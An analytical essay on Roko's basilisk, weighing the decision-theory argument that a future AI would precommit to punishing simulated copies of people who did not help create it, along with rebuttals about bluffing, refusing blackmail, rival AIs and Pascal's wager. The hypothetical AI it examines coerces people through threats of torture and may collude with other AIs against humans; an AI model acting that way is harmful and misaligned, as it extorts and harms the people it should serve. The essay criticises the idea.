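According to the St Jude letter, Carl Dobbit lost his job after forgetting to copy it. The letter gives no reason why forgetting would lead to losing a job, so a person who dismisses it has no argument to answer. Roko did give a reason why an AI would punish people, and calling the basilisk a chain letter doesn't show what is wrong with that reason. A water company's notice to boil tap water and warn the neighbours also combines a threat with a request to pass it on, but it would be unwise to ignore the notice for that reason.

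### The argument in steps

In Roko's argument, the AI wants to have existed sooner, and people living before it can foresee how it will treat them. It therefore precommits to punishing those who don't help create it, or simulated copies of them. That is, it commits in advance to doing something it would later have no reason to do.

It is hard to see how the AI's policy could influence people who lived before it. Roko relied here on ideas about Newcomb's problem, a puzzle that the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) gives a version in which a transparent box holds $1,000 and an opaque box holds either $1 million or nothing. You can take both boxes or only the opaque one. A predictor who is right 99% of the time has already set up the boxes and left. She put the million in the opaque box only if she expected you to leave the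 $1,000 behind.

Causal decision theory, the standard academic theory, recommends taking both boxes, because your choice can't change what is already in them. People who follow this advice leave with $11,000 on average, while people who take only the opaque box average $990,000.

Yudkowsky's timeless decision theory recommends taking only the opaque box. It treats your choice as the result of a calculation that the predictor has also done, using her model of you. Yudkowsky and Soares, whose later functional decision theory is of the same kind, compare this to two calculators on opposite sides of the globe. If one gives 7,336 as the sum of 6,288 and 1,048, the other will too, although neither affects the other.

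In Roko's argument, the AI is in the position of the person choosing boxes, and people in its past are the predictors. If they correctly predict that it would punish them for not helping, they help, so an AI that follows timeless decision theory seems to have a reason to be the kind that punishes. An AI that followed causal decision theory would not bother to punish anyone. Anyone who could read its program would know this and ignore the threat, as LessWrong's wiki points out.

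### What the AI would gain

Suppose that a share *q* of the people who foresee the AI's policy help to build it, and that each of them is worth 10 to the AI. Punishing each of the others costs it 1. The policy of punishing then yields, per person,

10*q* − (1 − *q*) = 11*q* − 1.

This is positive only if *q* is more than 1/11, or about 9%. The AI gains 1.2 per person if 20% of people comply, loses 0.45 if 5% comply, and loses 1 if nobody does.

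Once the AI exists, everyone has already helped or not helped. It gets 10*q* whether or not it punishes those who didn't help, and punishing them lowers its payoff by 1 − *q*. An AI that decides at that point gains nothing by punishing, whatever *q* is, so the argument needs a precommitment.

The numbers are invented, and the threshold depends on them. If the AI lost only 0.01 by punishing someone, it would be enough for one person in 1,001 to comply, and a superintelligence might well need few resources to run simulations. But this AI is meant to be benevolent, so its loss should include the suffering it causes. The example also assumes that nobody would have helped without the threat.

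Above all, the argument for the threat assumes that people's choices depend on the AI's actual policy. For that, people would have to predict the policy accurately, and nobody has a record of predicting superintelligences as Newcomb's predictor has of predicting choices. If people help because of something they read on a forum, the AI gets its 10*q* whether or not it punishes anyone, and it does best by punishing nobody.

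Like a chain letter, Roko's basilisk has force only if enough people act on it. A letter that requires 20 copies dies out unless about 5% of readers comply, and in this example the basilisk isn't worthwhile for the AI unless about 9% do. But obeying a chain letter only keeps it circulating and has no effect on whether the curse is real, whereas on Roko's reasoning, obeying the basilisk helps give the AI a motive to punish. By the argument's own logic, people who laugh at the basilisk and do nothing therefore weaken the threat.

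### Following through

LessWrong users had objected that punishing people afterwards would be a waste. Yudkowsky called this the "most blatant obstacle" in 2014, but he didn't think it was decisive, because reasoning like that behind timeless decision theory also challenges it. He put more weight on bluffing, since the AI, like Bob, does best if people believe in a punishment that it never carries out. He asked why anyone would bother learning to tell a bluff from a real commitment, when that would only give a blackmailer an incentive to follow through.

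### Refusing to be blackmailed

The example also shows why refusing to play might work. If the AI can predict that someone won't give in, it loses 1 by having a policy of punishing them. Yudkowsky gave Roko this answer in 2010, telling him to accept trades that benefit both sides and ignore blackmail.

Yudkowsky and Soares illustrate the case for refusing with another letter. You have heard a rumour that your house has termites, which would cost you $1 million. An honest predictor finds out whether the rumour is true, and writes to you only if either there are no termites and you will pay her $1,000 on getting the letter, or there are termites and you won't pay. If you are someone who pays, the letter always means you have no termites, but you lose $1,000 each time it comes. Paying doesn't affect whether you have termites, just as copying the St Jude letter doesn't affect whether you have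 car trouble, so the right policy is to refuse.

A person doesn't have to refuse every time. Yudkowsky has discussed a game in which two players get nothing unless they agree on how to split some money. He thinks $5 is his opponent's fair share. If the opponent demands $6, he accepts with a probability slightly below 5/6, so the demand earns slightly less than $5 on average. He was writing about threats in general, but the same method works in the example above. If people give in less than one time in eleven, the AI loses by punishing.

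One reply is that people can't bind themselves like this. *Explaining Roko's Basilisk*, a post on Freethought Blogs, grants that people have no airtight way to make commitments, but still recommends deciding not to let the basilisk affect your choices. RationalWiki's *Roko's basilisk* has a good answer to this. If the AI can simulate you accurately, it will see that you refuse. If it can't see that, its simulation isn't good enough to count as you, and the threat to punish you fails.

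It is also not necessarily too late to refuse once you have heard the argument. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2015) describes a similar case, in which a blackmailer already has a copy of an agent's original program and uses it to predict what the agent will do. The agent can still reason that the copy will reach the same conclusion it does, so if it decides now to refuse, the prediction will reflect that decision.

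None of this is a proof. According to LessWrong's wiki, nobody has formally worked out how to rule out blackmail among agents that reason this way. Nor has anyone shown that such agents would give in to blackmail, which Roko's argument requires.

### How many things have to be true

RationalWiki's editors list about ten assumptions behind the basilisk, including that this particular AI has a non-negligible chance of existing, that it can deduce a close copy of you, that it has no better use for its resources, and that it adopts timeless decision theory. If each of ten assumptions had an even chance of being true given the ones before it, the chance of all ten would be 1 in 1,024. With a 90% chance for each, it would be about 35%, so a long list proves little unless some of its items are doubtful. Several are very doubtful. For example, reconstructing someone long dead would need an enormous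 amount of information that no longer exists.

Two of the assumptions also conflict. The AI is in a hurry because people die before it can save them, but if it can recreate the dead well enough to punish them, it can presumably also recreate the people it was too late to save and give them pleasant lives. If it can't recreate people that well, it would be torturing a different person with your name. A commenter under *Explaining Roko's Basilisk* made this argument, then noticed a gap in it, which is that the AI might be able to copy only people who are still alive or whose brains have been preserved. The threat would then not apply to most of the dead.

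Yudkowsky had a simpler reason for doubting that a benevolent AI would do this. He wrote that if he expected a design to torture people who hadn't helped, he would "just build a different AI instead".

Someone in the original discussion suggested that even one in a billion was too high a probability for Roko's AI. Roko replied that 10⁵⁰ lives were at stake. Multiplying the two still gives 10⁴¹ lives. With stakes that large, almost no probability is small enough to ignore, and the argument becomes a version of Pascal's wager.

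### Other gods and the mongoose

Pascal argued that any chance of eternal reward, however small, outweighs the finite sacrifices of living as a Christian. The usual objection is that there are many possible gods, and some might punish belief in the wrong one. Philosophy Now's *Pascal's Artificial Intelligence Wager* calls this objection extremely effective. *AI risk is not a Pascal's wager*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, adds the possibility of a "God of Atheism" who deliberately hides from the world as a test.

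Pascal's wager still has defenders. *Pascal, Pascalberg, and friends* argues that some people are blameless, or even praiseworthy, for considering only one religion, so the wager can have Jewish and Muslim versions as well as a Christian one. That might excuse someone for ignoring other gods, but it doesn't make their own god more likely to exist, and hardly anybody was brought up to believe in the basilisk.

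Yudkowsky noted in the original discussion that it was just as reasonable to imagine an opposing AI as to imagine Roko's. According to RationalWiki, Roko compared the basilisk to Pascal's wager in 2020 and said that it has the same many-gods problem.

A commenter in the Lemmy thread invented "Feather's Mongoose", an AI that would punish anyone who tried to create the basilisk. This is like getting a second chain letter that promises bad luck to anyone who copies the first. You can't obey both, and neither contains any reason to believe it over the other. Another commenter asked what motive the mongoose would have, and suggested that an AI trying to maximize happiness would want to prevent the basilisk.

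If the basilisk and the mongoose each have a 1% chance of existing and their punishments are equally bad, helping to build the basilisk only trades one risk for another. If the mongoose's chance is 0.5%, helping still halves your risk. The objection therefore works only if the two chances are about equal, or if we know so little that we can't say which is larger. We do seem to know that little about superintelligences that nobody has built.

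### The case that it works on humans

The LessWrong user Horosphere was not satisfied with these answers. Horosphere asked for a decisive argument against the basilisk in a thread whose title begins *Are there any extremely strong arguments that acausal*, and a few months later wrote a post arguing that the basilisk may work on humans. In the post, Horosphere noted that LessWrong users agreed that the threat fails but gave different reasons, none of them conclusive.

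Horosphere's best point is that you only need to understand the part of a superintelligence's mind that decides whether to punish you, and the reasoning behind that decision may be simple enough for a human to follow. Horosphere also doubted that rival AIs would cancel one another out. The basilisk is the one people have heard of, so it may be a more natural policy for an AI to settle on. AIs that are good at cooperating might also agree not to harm each other while leaving humans out of the agreement, as humans do with animals.

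One respondent returned to bluffing, writing that you can't tell whether the AI would carry out its threat unless you have done something that looks like mathematics, and that the AI knows you can't. They recalled that Nate Soares, Yudkowsky's co-author, replied "Flatly: yes" when someone asked whether a superintelligence could make the chance of its punishing you smaller than one in 10²⁴.

Another argued that nobody knows what a future extorter would want, and that giving in to one threat encourages others to make more. Horosphere replied that we can't predict a chess program's moves either, but we can still say that it would give up a pawn rather than a queen. The answer was that we know the rules of chess and have watched many games, but have no comparable knowledge of how superintelligences bargain.

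Horosphere is right that no single reply is a proof, and that rival threats don't have to balance exactly. But Horosphere asks critics to show that punishment is almost impossible, and the lack of such a proof isn't evidence that the punishment will happen. The point about simple reasoning also doesn't solve the problem of bluffing, because a person may understand an argument for punishing people and still have no way of knowing whether the AI acts on it.

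### The case for mockery

Even someone who can't find the mistake in Roko's argument has a reason to be suspicious of it. People who want something often invent threats, and a person who gives in to any threat that sounds bad enough will obey whoever invents the worst one. This is an opinion about how to treat threats, but the long history of luck letters supports it.

The suspicion applies better to the copypasta, which asks readers to spread it, than to Roko's post, which argued against building such an AI. *Explaining Roko's Basilisk* similarly argues that if the idea had been a ploy for donations, Yudkowsky would have promoted it instead of banning it.

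A joke may also help people who would keep thinking about the subject if they were given a technical answer. Horosphere at first dismissed the basilisk, though uneasily, because of causal decision theory. Then they learned about functional decision theory, "at which point it made sense". Replying to critics of the later post, they wrote that even if they could help make AI safe, they wouldn't, because of the basilisk. This one case is evidence that careful rebuttals can fail to reassure someone, but it doesn't show that jokes would have worked better, which nobody seems to have tested.

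LessWrong users made such jokes too. In *xkcd on the AI box experiment*, a discussion of a comic that mentioned the basilisk, one user warned that anyone who posted about it would be doomed to a universe where every other post was about it. Another wrote, "You've been rokorolled." Both knew the argument and could laugh at it, though perhaps it had never frightened them.

Some critics mock the believers instead. West Coast Stat Views' *I probably should have worked in a Matrix reference* (2026) asks readers whether they would be terrified to hear that somebody might build a simulation and torture a character based on them in it. This is a fair way to question whether the copy would be you. The post then calls the people behind such ideas "as flaky as your grandmother's best biscuits".

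*Explaining Roko's Basilisk* objects to mocking people who probably have an underlying mental condition. One of its commenters, who has obsessive-compulsive disorder, wasn't worried by the basilisk but had spent huge amounts of time worrying about things just as unlikely. Someone like that might be relieved to hear the basilisk compared to The Game, but being called flaky would probably give them another worry.
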